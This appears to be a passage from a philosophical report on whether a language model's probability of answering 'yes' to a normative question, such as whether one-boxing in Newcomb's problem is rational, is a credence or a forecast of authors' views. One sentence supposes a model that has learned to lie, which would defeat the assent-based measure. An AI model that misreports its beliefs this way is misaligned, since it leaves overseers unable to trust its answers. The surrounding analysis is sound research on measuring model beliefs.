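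In Newcomb's problem, the shared evidence is the known arguments. Suppose the thinker is 80% confident that these arguments tend to lead people to the rational choice, so that each author's reliability is 0.55, and 20% confident that they tend to mislead, so that it is 0.45. If 60 authors favour two-boxing and 40 favour one-boxing, her credence in two-boxing is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.79. With a million authors split in the same proportion, it would be 0.80. It cannot exceed 0.80 because the split is equally probable whether two-boxing is rational and the arguments are good or one-boxing is rational and the arguments mislead. Nearly all her confidence in two-boxing comes from her prior confidence in the arguments.

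If she supported that prior by observing that philosophers do well on conceptual questions in general, she would be using a figure for the wrong class of questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between independence and competence. The more of the authors' shared circumstances she takes as given, the more plausible it is that their remaining differences are independent. But she is then asking how reliable people are on this puzzle after reading these arguments, and it is much less obvious that they do better than chance.

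Critics of jury theorems often object that there may be no fact for the voters to be right about. If nothing makes either choice rational, then *r* has no meaning and the calculation can't be done. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorems don't require moral or other normative facts to exist independently of human attitudes. Facts that a society has constructed are enough, provided they existed before the vote.

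### Pooling opinions

Statisticians and philosophers have studied how to combine experts' probabilities for decades. The classic review, *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986), deals mainly with forming a consensus within a group and helping someone outside the group use its opinions. The right answer can differ between these two tasks even when the opinions are the same.

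The simplest method is linear pooling, which takes a weighted average. If author *i* has a credence *pᵢ* in two-boxing and a weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1, the pooled credence is

*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *wₙpₙ*

If 100 authors have equal weights and each is completely certain, every two-boxer contributes 1/100 and every one-boxer contributes 0, so 60 two-boxers produce a pooled credence of 0.60. In this special case, the pooled credence equals the opinion share, and a model's forecast of 0.60 for two-boxing could be taken for a pooled credence of this kind.

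If the authors are less than certain, the pooled credence usually differs from the share who favour two-boxing. If the 60 two-boxers each have a credence of 0.7 in two-boxing and the 40 one-boxers each have a credence of 0.1, the pooled credence is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.46, even though most authors favour two-boxing. In the 2009 survey, nearly half of the philosophers who favoured one-boxing only leaned toward it.

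One possible justification for averaging is a theorem that János Aczél and Carl Wagner, and separately Kevin McConway, proved in the early 1980s. Dietrich and List (2014) set it out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. If there are more than two possibilities, linear pooling, which takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities, is the only method that meets two conditions: the group's probability for any claim depends only on its members' probabilities for that claim, and the group adopts any set of opinions that all its members share. Dietrich and List think these conditions suit a group that wants to represent its members fairly, but they doubt that the conditions suit a group that wants the truth. If several experts each reach a probability of 0.9 from separate private evidence, their combined evidence probably supports a higher probability, but the average is still 0.9.

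For truth-seeking groups, Dietrich and List recommend two other methods. If the members' evidence is private apart from some common background, the group should multiply their probabilities and rescale the results to add up to 1. If the members all have the same evidence but interpret it differently, the group should take a geometric average, by multiplying the probabilities and then taking a root.

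The choice of pooling method matters a great deal when a debate is divided. Suppose 60 authors have a credence of 0.55 in two-boxing and 40 have a credence of 0.45. Linear pooling and equally weighted geometric pooling both give 0.51. Multiplication, calculated as for independent authors, gives 0.98. Philosophers working on Newcomb's problem are much closer to sharing the same evidence than to having private evidence, so 0.51 is the more sensible figure for them. Geometric pooling and multiplication, the two methods designed to find the truth, both fail if some authors are certain of two-boxing and others are certain of one-boxing, because each option then gets a probability of zero from someone. This is also the only case in which linear pooling returns the opinion share.

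The thinker, however, is an outsider trying to learn from the authors, not a member of their group looking for a compromise. The Bayesian approach to that task goes back to *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris 1974). In a sequel, *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), a decision maker who consults a single calibrated expert about an uncertain quantity should multiply the expert's probabilities by her own prior probabilities and rescale the results. Dietrich and List describe a more general form, in which a Bayesian observer treats the whole set of opinions as data. She needs a probability for every possible set of opinions, given each way the world might be, and they remark that it is unclear where such a rich model could come from in practice. The earlier example, in which 65% or 55% of authors defend two-boxing depending on which choice is rational, is a tiny model of this kind, and its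 two percentages are invented.

Averaging and Bayes' theorem sometimes agree. *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating* (Genest and Schervish, 1985) considers a decision maker who has specified only the average of the probabilities she expects from the experts. If she also requires her method to meet a certain consistency condition, Bayes' theorem leads her to a linear pool. One term in this pool is her own prior credence, so she still needs a view before she hears from anyone.

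### Learning whom to trust

We can check how reliable weather forecasters are by comparing their forecasts with the weather, but we have no record of correct answers to compare with philosophers' views on Newcomb's problem. Bourget and Chalmers mention the argument that philosophers should be treated as experts because they have reflected on these questions for years, and in science we take wide agreement among experts as strong evidence, for example about climate change. Bourget and Chalmers don't rely on this argument because many people will doubt the comparison with science, for example because philosophers' views have arguably converged less over time than scientists' views.

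Without checked answers, one might try to estimate reliability from how often authors agree. Suppose several authors have answered a great many yes-or-no questions, and all are equally reliable and independent given the right answers. If each is right 55% of the time, the probability that any two agree, by both being right or both being wrong, is 0.55² + 0.45², or 0.505. An observer who found that rate of agreement could work backwards to a reliability of 0.55, but authors who are right 45% of the time would agree exactly as often. The rate of agreement therefore shows how far the authors' reliability is from chance, but not whether it is above or below. On the split of 60 to 40, a reliability of 0.55 gives a credence of 0.98, while a reliability of 0.45 gives 0.02.

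A language model trained on unlabelled text faces a similar difficulty. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, the researchers used artificial arithmetic to test their idea that models learn which authors are truthful. They gave each operator two interpretations, such as addition and subtraction, and picked one at random to count as true. They then trained a small transformer on equations from several simulated authors, some of whom mostly used the true interpretations and some the false ones. When the training data contained a cluster of truthful authors, the model extended an author's habits to an operator it had never seen that author use, giving true answers for an author who had been truthful so far and false answers for one who had not. Without such a cluster, because each author was truthful about a different set of operators, the model mostly gave false answers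 for the most truthful author.

These results support the claim that models can learn which authors resemble one another. They don't show that a model can identify the truthful cluster, because the researchers assigned the labels at random, and swapping them would have left the equations unchanged. Similarly, a model trained on philosophy could learn that two-boxers tend to share other views without learning whether those views are true.

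Checked answers can break the symmetry. The researchers also fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on a few hundred truthful answers to questions about common misconceptions. On unrelated questions, the share of its answers that an automatic judge rated truthful rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers instead lowered it to 10%. However, the researchers counted text as truthful if it fits the facts that most experts in a field accept. By that standard, the majority view among decision theorists on Newcomb's problem would be true by definition.

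A developer could avoid this by fine-tuning only on questions whose answers people have checked, and hope that the weight the model gives to certain kinds of author carries over to Newcomb's problem. But no checked answer would show whether authors who are careful with probability, for instance, are also more reliable about rational choice.

More recent evidence also suggests that models don't always use information about reliability when they have it. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models questions with numerical answers, such as the share of Americans who held some opinion in a given year. They then told each model that a named news site had given a different figure and asked what it thought now. The 132 sites varied widely in their independent reliability ratings. The models were close to chance at revising their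 answers more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were no better. Several simple instructions helped, including asking the models to rate a site's reliability before answering.

The most recent of these models was GPT-5, and newer systems have since overtaken it. The test also used claims supplied in a prompt, so it didn't measure the weight that training gives to different authors. Ashkinaze and colleagues generated the figures independently of the sites, so the reliable sites were no more accurate than the others within the experiment. Still, every site in the study had a reliability rating, whereas nobody has such ratings for authors on Newcomb's problem.

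If true theories were simpler, training might favour them because they are easier to learn, and a model might not need to judge authors. Krestnikov tested a version of this idea by training models on a mix of correct multiplications and ones that followed a false rule, which added an amount from a fixed table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. If training favoured simpler systems, the correct answers should have received a larger share of the probability as the table grew. In models with 86 million parameters, that share was 55.6% with the one-entry table and between 51% and 53% with the other three. The result doesn't support the hope that training will pick out the better decision theory by its simplicity.

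The thinker could assess the arguments about the boxes herself. If she found the case for two-boxing convincing, she would have a reason to regard two-boxers as the more reliable authors. But she could not then count their agreement as further support for two-boxing, because her only reason for trusting them would be that they agree with her.

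## Reporting what people call rational and judging what is rational

A historian who writes "for evidential theorists, one-boxing is rational" is reporting their view without judging what a person in front of the boxes ought to do. If the context already makes clear whose view she is describing, she may write only "one-boxing is rational". A thinker who has worked through the arguments and reached that conclusion would use the same words to state their own judgment about what the person ought to do.

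Normative words make it especially easy to report other people's views without labelling them as such. Someone who writes "it will rain tomorrow" is normally giving her own forecast, and has to say so if she is only repeating someone else's. But a guidebook author can write "you must take off your shoes in the temple" whether or not she shares the religion, because her readers want to know the custom, and that depends on what the worshippers accept. Readers who ask which choice is rational in Newcomb's problem want to know more than who accepts which answer.

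### One sentence from three writers

Suppose the sentence "one-boxing is rational" appears in a historian's account of the debate, in a two-boxer's explanation of the other side, and in an essay by a convinced one-boxer.

The philosopher R. M. Hare described something close to the historian's use in *The Language of Morals* (1952). In a passage that Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen quotes in *Logic Fact and representation* (1993), Hare says that a person can say "You ought to go and call on the So-and-sos" without making a value judgement. She may mean only that a visit would meet a standard accepted by people in general, or by people of some understood kind. Hare describes such a judgement as in "inverted commas", as if the speaker were quoting. The historian similarly means that one-boxing meets a standard that evidential theorists accept.

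For Hare, the primary use of "ought" is to prescribe, so anyone who agrees that she ought to do something in a certain situation, and then doesn't do it, must have agreed insincerely. By this test, a one-boxer who takes both boxes was never really convinced. That seems too harsh on a sincere one-boxer who is tempted by the extra $1,000. But the test does pick out a real difference between her and the historian, who can take both boxes without any hint of insincerity. Rønnow-Rasmussen interprets this as a difference between two speech acts, telling someone to make something the case and telling someone that something is the case. Hare denied that this makes "ought" ambiguous, and Rønnow-Rasmussen is inclined to disagree. On either view, a reader may be unable to tell from the words alone which act a writer is performing.

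The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguishes two points of view on rules in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagines an observer who has watched a traffic signal for some time and says only that the traffic will probably stop when the light turns red. For this observer, the red light is a sign that people will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain. The drivers treat the light as a reason to stop, and they criticise anyone who doesn't. Hart calls the drivers' point of view internal and the observer's external.

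Hart used this contrast against theories that treat statements of obligation as predictions of punishment. If "he had an obligation to report for military service" meant that he would probably suffer for staying away, it would be a contradiction to add that he had bribed the police and had no chance of being caught. But people say such things and understand them. Similarly, a one-boxer can say without contradiction that one-boxing is rational although every living decision theorist will call it a mistake, so by "rational" she can't mean that decision theorists will probably approve.

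An external observer who knows far more than the one watching the traffic can report that a group accepts certain rules and explain how its members use them, without accepting the rules herself. In a *Postscript* to the book, Hart defends this possibility against Ronald Dworkin, whom he reads as claiming that no outsider's description could do justice to the participants' perspective. Hart replies that "[d]escription may still be description, even when what is described is an evaluation." He argues that a theorist must understand what it is to take the internal point of view, and in that limited sense be able to put herself in an insider's place, but need not endorse what the insider accepts.

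On Hart's account, a language model could grasp why the argument for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is so persuasive without becoming a two-boxer. It might just be a better observer of the debate than a model that only matched word frequencies.

When the two-boxer explains the other side, she writes that one-boxing is rational because people who take one box can expect to leave with far more money. She is reasoning as an evidential theorist would, without being one, and may not be reporting anyone's opinion. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called such statements detached. In his example, a dinner guest tells a vegetarian friend that he should not eat a dish because it contains meat, though the speaker may have no objection to eating meat. Similarly, lawyers can tell clients what their duties are under laws that the lawyers consider unjust.

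In *Detached Statements*, McBride (2017) contrasts detached statements with committed ones, whose speakers express acceptance of the relevant point of view. McBride analyses detached statements as wide-scope normative conditionals, in which "ought" governs a whole if-then claim. On this kind of analysis, the two-boxer means roughly that a person ought to see to it that, if she accepts evidential theory, she takes one box. She could comply by taking one box or by giving up the theory.

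A detached statement can be true even if nobody who holds the view agrees with it. Suppose every evidential theorist has miscalculated and recommends one box against a predictor who is right 50.04% of the time. The historian should report that they consider one-boxing rational, but the two-boxer should say that two-boxing is rational from the evidential point of view, because the predictor's accuracy is below the 50.05% threshold.

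| Writer of "one-boxing is rational" | What the writer means | What would show a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Historian of the debate | Evidential theorists accept one-boxing as the rational choice | Papers in which they recommend two boxes |
| Two-boxer explaining the other side | One-boxing is the right choice by the standards of evidential theory | An error in working out what the theory implies |
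| Convinced one-boxer | A person in front of the boxes ought to take one | A sound argument for taking both |

A language model that predicts text well has to distinguish these uses, because different continuations follow them. The historian is likely to give names and dates next, the two-boxer to raise an objection, and the one-boxer to answer that objection. But a model could learn this about writers without itself judging that one-boxing is rational.

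### Knowing everything about the debate

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that "good" cannot be defined. Whatever definition someone proposes, such as "pleasant", one can still sensibly ask whether everything that fits it is good. Philosophers call this the open-question argument. Hare, in a remark Kovesi quotes, agreed with Moore that something about how we use the word rules out the kind of definition he attacked.

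A similar question stays open in Newcomb's problem. Someone can learn that most decision theorists call two-boxing rational and still ask whether it is. This suggests an argument about the two states of mind:

1. A person can be certain of every sociological proposition about the debate and still be undecided about whether one-boxing is rational.
2. A credence that one-boxing is rational cannot leave that question untouched, because to have one is to take some position on it, however tentative.
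3. Therefore, being certain of the sociological propositions is a different state from having a credence in the normative one.

One test of the first premise is to imagine someone who knows what every philosopher has written about the boxes, why they wrote it, and what their successors will write in the next thousand years. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Metaethical Implications*, defend a general principle that supports the premise. For any non-moral property, they argue, a person can be certain that an act has it without being certain that it makes the act right or indicates that the act is right. Their principle concerns morality, but it seems just as plausible for rational choice.

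However, the first premise does not yet describe anyone who lacks a credence, because an undecided person may have a credence of 0.5. We can avoid this problem by comparing two people who know everything about the debate and make identical forecasts. One has a credence of 0.9 in one-boxing and the other has 0.1. Since their forecasts are the same but their credences differ, neither person's credence can simply be her forecast.

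Each of these people has a credence, even if at least one of them is being unreasonable. Someone might argue that at least one must be, because complete knowledge of the debate would justify only one credence. But that argument assumes more than sociology, because how reliable philosophers are on Newcomb's problem doesn't depend only on what people believe or write.

The argument doesn't show that rationality is independent of what people accept. A person can be sure that a glass contains water and still wonder whether it contains H₂O, although water is H₂O. Moore's critics make the same point about goodness. Rationality might likewise be some fact about human practice, even if people can be certain of that fact without realising it settles what is rational.

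### If practice settles the answer, or nothing does

*Rules, Reasons, and Acceptance* (Perry 2012) explains Hart's theory of how practice can create rules. On this theory, a society has a rule when it has a certain social practice, which consists of behaviour and an attitude to that behaviour. Perry thinks the theory has serious problems as an account of social rules in general. But it is attractive for etiquette. If people take off their hats indoors and criticise those who don't, that seems to be enough for there to be a rule about hats.

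Suppose rationality worked in a similar way, so that whichever choice most decision theorists accept as the standard is rational because they accept it. In the 2020 survey, 73% of decision theorists favoured two boxes. Someone certain of both that figure and this theory of rationality should have a credence of 1, not 0.73, that two-boxing is rational. So even if rationality depended entirely on opinion, the share of experts who favour a choice would not be the credence to have that the choice is rational. Someone else could know the same figure but doubt the theory, so the first premise of the argument still holds too.

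More plausibly, practice settles only part of what is rational. The practice of chess players settles how a bishop moves, but not whether a particular sacrifice is sound. Similarly, shared practice might settle what "rational" means and that a person who cares only about money should prefer a certain $1,000,000 to a certain $1,000. One-boxers and two-boxers agree on this, but they have no shared practice that settles how many boxes to take, since each side criticises the choice the other recommends.

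Our concept of rational choice may be too vague to settle such a strange case, just as "bald" is too vague to settle whether some men with thinning hair are bald. Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, draws on Stephen Schiffer's account of such borderline cases. Sally may be torn about whether to call Tom bald, but she doesn't think she has failed to discover some further fact about his baldness. Ridge agrees with Schiffer that being torn in this way is not uncertainty, and adds that people agonise over hard normative questions but not over whether to call someone bald.

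If Newcomb's problem is a borderline case, a person who knew this might reasonably have a low credence that one-boxing is rational and a low credence that two-boxing is, because neither claim would be clearly true. This would not change her forecast of what an author who takes a side believes. She also could not learn that the question has no answer just from philosophers' disagreement about it, since geologists once disagreed about whether continents move, and that question had an answer.

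### Degrees of confidence in a norm

So far, this report has treated a credence in "one-boxing is rational" as a degree of confidence like any other. Cognitivists, who hold that normative judgements are beliefs, can accept this as it stands. For them, a credence of 0.7 that one-boxing is rational is the same kind of state as a credence of 0.7 that it will rain.

Expressivists hold that normative judgements express something closer to a desire or a plan than to an ordinary belief. According to Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), to call an act rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. According to Gibbard's later *Thinking How to Live* (2003), to judge that one ought to do something, all things considered, is to plan to do it. Gibbard accepts that people have normative beliefs. Ridge quotes Gibbard as saying "I genuinely believe that pain is bad" and that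 expressivism explains what that belief consists in.

In his early work, Gibbard represents the content of normative judgements with pairs of a possible world and a complete system of norms. To accept a judgement is to rule out some of these pairs. Suppose there are only two possible worlds, one in which most authors defend two-boxing and one in which most defend one-boxing, and two systems of norms, one evidential and one causal, which makes four pairs. Someone who learns that most authors defend two-boxing rules out the two pairs that contain the other world, but keeps both systems of norms. Someone who becomes convinced that one-boxing is rational rules out the two pairs that contain the causal norms, but may still not know which view most authors defend.

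An expressivist could represent degrees of confidence by giving each pair a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The credence in one-boxing would then be the total weight of the pairs whose norms permit it. But she would still have to explain what it is, psychologically, to give some weight to a system of norms.

Michael Smith's *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, first published in 2002, gives the best-known argument that expressivists cannot explain degrees of confidence in evaluative judgements. Such judgements vary in certitude (how confident a person is), importance (how much value or weight she gives to the thing she is judging) and robustness (how well her confidence would survive new information). Certitude and importance can vary independently. A person might be only 55% confident that one-boxing is rational but think that, if it is, taking both boxes is a disastrous mistake.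 She might also be 99% confident that she should buy the cheaper of two identical pens and think that it hardly matters. Desires, however, seem to vary only in strength and stability. If strength represents importance and stability represents robustness, no feature of desire is left to represent certitude.

One response is to use desires about desires. The strength of a person's desire to keep her promises could represent importance, and the strength of her desire to have that desire could represent her certitude that she should keep them. Smith objects that one could just as well swap the two. MacAskill and colleagues add that credence has a maximum of 1, but desire has no obvious maximum. They also imagine a demon who threatens to harm a person's family unless she desires to keep her promises. She may then want very badly to have that desire without becoming any more confident that she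 has a reason to keep them.

Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, proposes that a person who wonders what she ought to do is wondering what an improved version of herself would want her to do. Improvement might mean being very clever and fully informed. Her certitude that she ought to take one box is her confidence that this improved self would want her to, and importance is how strongly the improved self would want it. The account remains expressivist because she must also want to do what her improved self would want her to do.

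On Lenman's account, then, a normative credence involves a kind of forecast about a single imaginary adviser whom the thinker wants to follow, not about authors in general. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person could be certain of what her improved self would want and still be unsure whether doing it would be right. This is Moore's open question again, and it seems to me a serious problem for any account that reduces normative uncertainty to uncertainty about what some adviser would want.

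Ridge once tried to solve this problem by making certitude depend partly on how strongly a person wants to follow the adviser, relative to her other desires. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson pointed out that falling in love would then make her less confident in all her normative judgements, because her new desires would make her desire to follow the adviser relatively weaker. Ridge now accepts that this is absurd and gives a different reply to Smith.

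Ridge's newer proposal starts from the idea that a person's credences show in what she would risk. Someone who crosses the road when traffic has a red light is betting her life that the drivers will stop. It is harder to bet on whether one-boxing is rational, because no bookmaker could settle the bet. But we can imagine someone who wants to choose rationally, whatever that involves, and ask how much she would sacrifice of the other things she values to make a choice that is rational only if one-boxing is. Cognitivists who explain credence through betting also need an account like this. Ridge concludes that expressivists can use the same account and don't have to find certitude in the structure of a desire.

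This reply is promising because it gives confidence in norms and confidence in rain a common measure, but it is not a complete defence of expressivism. Ridge assumes that expressivists can solve the Frege–Geach problem, which is to explain how normative words keep their meaning in sentences that don't express acceptance of a norm. For example, a committed two-boxer can say "if one-boxing is rational, most decision theorists are wrong". Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that any version of expressivism that has any chance of solving this problem can also answer Smith. If neither reply works, we have a reason to doubt expressivism, but not to equate a credence with an opinion share.

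### A system that describes norms and accepts none

A system might report what every camp considers rational, work out what each camp's norms imply in new cases, and predict how the camp's members will respond to objections, without accepting any of these norms itself.

For a cognitivist, the system has a normative credence if, besides its beliefs about the camps, it has some degree of belief about which choice is rational. Cognitivism as such doesn't require the system to want anything or to be disposed to follow the norms it believes correct, so it could be 70% confident that two-boxing is rational and have no inclination to two-box. But the cognitivist can't infer from the accuracy of the system's descriptions that it has such a belief, since those descriptions could all come from beliefs about people.

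On Gibbard's account, the system has no normative credence. It may have ruled out every possible world except the actual one, but it has not ruled out any norms or begun to favour some over others. This differs from a credence of 0.5, because a philosopher evenly divided between one-boxing and two-boxing is drawn to both, and the system is drawn to neither. It could still write "one-boxing is rational" to report a view, as the historian does, or as the two-boxer does when explaining the other side, and its reports could always be correct.

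Ridge's account depends on what the system would risk on the claim that one-boxing is rational, so it applies only if the system has preferences that could give it something to lose. On Lenman's account, even if the system perfectly predicted what a cleverer and better-informed version of itself would want it to choose, it would have no credence in that claim unless it also wanted to choose accordingly.

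## Reading a credence from a model's output probabilities

Even with an exact definition of a normative credence, we would need a way to find out whether a language model has one, and how high it is. The most direct method is to ask the model whether one-boxing is rational and look at the probability it gives to "yes". That probability is part of the model's predictive distribution, which pretraining shaped to forecast what authors write. If the method works, we can read a model's credence from its forecast of one kind of text, the answer to a direct question.

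### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues call their version of this method the Minimal Assent Connection. Credences attach to propositions, but a language model assigns probabilities to tokens, so they put the proposition into a question. For any proposition *p*, one can give the model the text "Is it the case that *p*?" and measure the probability it assigns to an affirmative reply.

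The probability of "yes" alone would be too low, because a model might also agree by saying "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". Hofweber and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all such replies. This total is the model's assent probability, as(*p*). It is still too low to be a credence, because some of the remaining probability goes to replies that avoid the question, such as a chatbot's statement that it cannot address issues of this kind. So they also add up the probabilities of "no", "never" and other denials to get a dissent probability, ds(*p*), and define the model's credence as

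cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

Counting only "yes" and "no" may be close enough in practice, though one would have to check this for each model.

Suppose a pretrained model has learned how philosophers answer the question "Is one-boxing rational?" It gives "yes" a probability of 0.28, "no" 0.35, and all other responses, such as "that depends on the predictor" or a joke about the money, a total of 0.37. Its credence in one-boxing is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.35), or 0.44. Because this calculation leaves out all other responses, the result is the share of one-boxers among philosophers who took a side in the 2020 survey.

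If the prompt had a byline naming a decision theorist, the model's probability for one-boxing should fall to about 0.22, but it would be strange to say that the model had lost half its confidence in one-boxing. Hofweber and colleagues avoid this problem by always using the bare question. But some people answer bare questions about Newcomb's problem more often than others in the training data, and the model's probabilities will reflect who those people are.

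Hofweber and colleagues can accept all this, since on their view a purely pretrained model has no beliefs, and the formula measures only how strong a model's beliefs are if it has any. But the calculation is the same for a model fine-tuned for truthfulness, which might score 0.44 just because its fine-tuning didn't cover Newcomb's problem and left its pretrained forecast unchanged.

They add that the formula captures only "revealed belief", the belief shown in answers to questions. The formula would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

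### A claim and its denial

The definition doesn't require a model's credences in a claim and its denial to add up to 1, and in a pretrained model they often won't. People who ask "Is one-boxing irrational?" may tend to be two-boxers who are about to answer yes. A model that has learned this might assign 0.44 to the claim that one-boxing is rational and 0.66 to its denial, for a total of 1.10. Both numbers could be perfect forecasts, because they concern replies in two different sets of conversations.

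The model's two probabilities are defective as credences, and Hofweber and colleagues use a theorem of the philosopher James Joyce to explain why. The Brier score measures the inaccuracy of a set of credences by adding up the squared distances between each credence and the truth, counting true claims as 1 and false ones as 0, so lower scores are better. We can compare the model's pair, which doesn't add up to 1, with 0.39 and 0.61, which do.

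| Credences in "one-boxing is rational" and its denial | Score if one-boxing is rational | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 and 0.66 | 0.749 | 0.309 |
| 0.39 and 0.61 | 0.744 | 0.304 |

The second pair is more accurate whichever choice is rational. Joyce proved that for any set of credences that breaks the laws of probability, there is another set that obeys those laws and is more accurate whatever the world is like. A thinker who wants accurate credences therefore has a reason to give up 0.44 and 0.66, but someone forecasting the replies to two questions does not.

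If a model's probabilities for a claim and its denial add up to 1, that doesn't show they are credences, because forecasts of what a consistent group of people believe would add up to 1 too. Probabilities that don't add up to 1 are also hard to interpret. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned model that gives 0.44 to a claim and 0.66 to its denial may be falling short of a standard of rationality, or may be reproducing the inconsistencies of its pretraining text, as pretraining rewarded it for doing. They suggest training models from scratch on text whose inconsistency researchers control.

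### Bridge principles

Philosophers have raised more basic objections to reading credences from probabilities. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) examine several bridge principles, which are rules for matching a given output probability to a credence, if any. They think language models plausibly have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. Their main worry is that researchers' methods may not detect credences even if models have them.

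Their simple bridge principle equates credence with the probability of "yes", and they reject it because other words can also express agreement. Their additive principle adds up the probabilities of all affirmative words. It fails because models give some probability to irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle" or "Basingstoke", so the totals for affirming and denying a claim don't add up to 1. Their normalised principle divides the affirmative total by the sum of the affirmative and negative totals, which is essentially the formula of Hofweber and colleagues.

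The normalised principle excludes "triangle" because that word expresses no attitude to the claim, but it also excludes "probably", "perhaps", "unlikely" and "unsure", which do express one. Suppose a model's probabilities for answers to "Is one-boxing rational?" are 0.05 for "yes", 0.01 for "no" and 0.90 for "unlikely". The formula gives the model a credence of 0.83 that one-boxing is rational, although the model would nearly always answer "unlikely".

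Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged and emphatic answers. They want to ask whether a model that writes "I am certain" really has a high credence, and they couldn't ask this if such phrases helped determine its credence. That is a good reason to treat "I am quite sure that *p*" as a plain assent with a comment attached, but it doesn't make 0.83 a sensible credence to assign to the model that mostly answers "unlikely".

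Hedged answers are also hard to count. Keeling and Street ask how one would combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". The word "probably" already expresses a degree of confidence, which is on a different scale from the probability the model assigns to the word. Many researchers instead instruct the model to answer only "yes" or "no", but Hofweber and colleagues prefer not to, because the instruction changes the text that the model is continuing.

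Rewording a question can also change the probability a model gives to "yes", even when the meaning stays the same, as with "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" If a principle relies on one wording, we need a reason to prefer that wording to the others. Averaging over many wordings would help only if we knew which wordings to include and how much weight to give each.

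Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a single hidden number from a model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief, and test whether it predicts how the model will respond to new prompts. This avoids choosing a wording. They conclude that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that more capable models are generally more predictable in this way. On this approach, a credence is whatever best explains a pattern of responses. We similarly infer a friend's confidence from many remarks and choices, not from one answer.

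This is the best reply to the rewording objection, but it alone wouldn't distinguish a credence in one-boxing from a forecast of what authors believe. A model that had learned what share of authors favor one-boxing might use that number to answer dozens of differently worded questions about whether one-boxing is rational. To show that the hidden number was a credence, researchers would need prompts that someone with that credence would answer differently from someone using the number to forecast authors' opinions.

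### Temperature and sampling

Keeling and Street also consider settings that the user of a model controls. Software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, which the user can adjust by setting a temperature, *T*. The software divides the model's raw scores for the tokens by *T* before converting them to probabilities. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and a high one brings the probabilities closer together. In the Newcomb example, the ratio of the probabilities of "yes" and "no" becomes (0.28/0.35)^(1/*T*).

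| Temperature | Supposed credence in one-boxing |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.47 |

If the model has a credence, its weights presumably encode it, so a user shouldn't be able to change the credence by adjusting a setting outside the model.

The sampling method also affects how often a model gives each answer. In top-*p* sampling, the software draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. In our example, a threshold of 0.3 would leave only "no", which has a probability of 0.35, so the model would answer "no" every time. Some researchers estimate a model's confidence from how consistently it repeats an answer, and would conclude that this model is certain. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), such estimates assume that variation in sampled answers reflects a model's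 uncertainty, though researchers usually leave this premise unstated.

Keeling and Street answer these two objections themselves. They say we can set the temperature to 1, the value developers typically use in training, and sample from all the tokens. These settings are not arbitrary, because they preserve the probabilities the model learned.

The reply rebuts the charge of distortion. But a pretrained model learned how texts continue, so settings that preserve its probabilities give us an undistorted forecast of what authors would write, which brings us no closer to a credence of the model's own. Keeling and Street acknowledge that nobody has yet explained why a model's credences, if it has any, should reliably show in how often it gives each answer.

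### The coin

In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) suggest why such an explanation is hard to find. They distinguish between estimating how a text continues, giving the best answer to a question, and estimating the probability of an event. These tasks have different ideal output probabilities, even when the possible outputs are the same words.

Their example is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A model continuing stories about coin tosses should match how often writers report heads, which depends on writers' habits as well as on coins. If writers favour heads for no good reason, the right probability for "heads" as the next word might be 0.85.

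Now suppose that someone rewards the model for correctly guessing the next toss. If it guesses heads every time, it will be right 70% of the time. If it guesses heads on a random 70% of tosses and tails on the rest, it will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of the time. The best policy is therefore to give "heads" a probability of 1, although the coin often lands tails. The right answer to "What is the probability that the coin will land heads?" is 70%, not 0.85 or 1, and one would have to ask the model that question directly to get it.

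| Task | Ideal output for the coin | Ideal output for "Is one-boxing rational?" |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a text | "Heads" as often as writers report it | "Yes" as often as writers say it |
| Give the best answer | "Heads" every time | The answer more likely to be right, every time |
| State a probability | "70%" | A number for how likely it is that one-boxing is rational |

Pretraining sets the first of these tasks. Fine-tuning with rewards pushes a model towards the second, because each answer is rewarded individually and the reward is highest if the model always gives the best one. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model's probabilities, so a chatbot's probabilities for "yes" and "no" are likely to be a compromise between how people answer and which answer earns more reward.

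This is a serious problem for the Minimal Assent Connection. Suppose a fine-tuned model did have a credence of 0.4 in one-boxing, and its training had taught it to always give the answer most likely to be right. It would answer "no" with a probability near 1, so the formula would assign it a credence near 0 in one-boxing. The formula may therefore recover the share of authors who hold an opinion when applied to a pretrained model, but it may turn a slight preference into near-certainty when applied to a model trained to give right answers.

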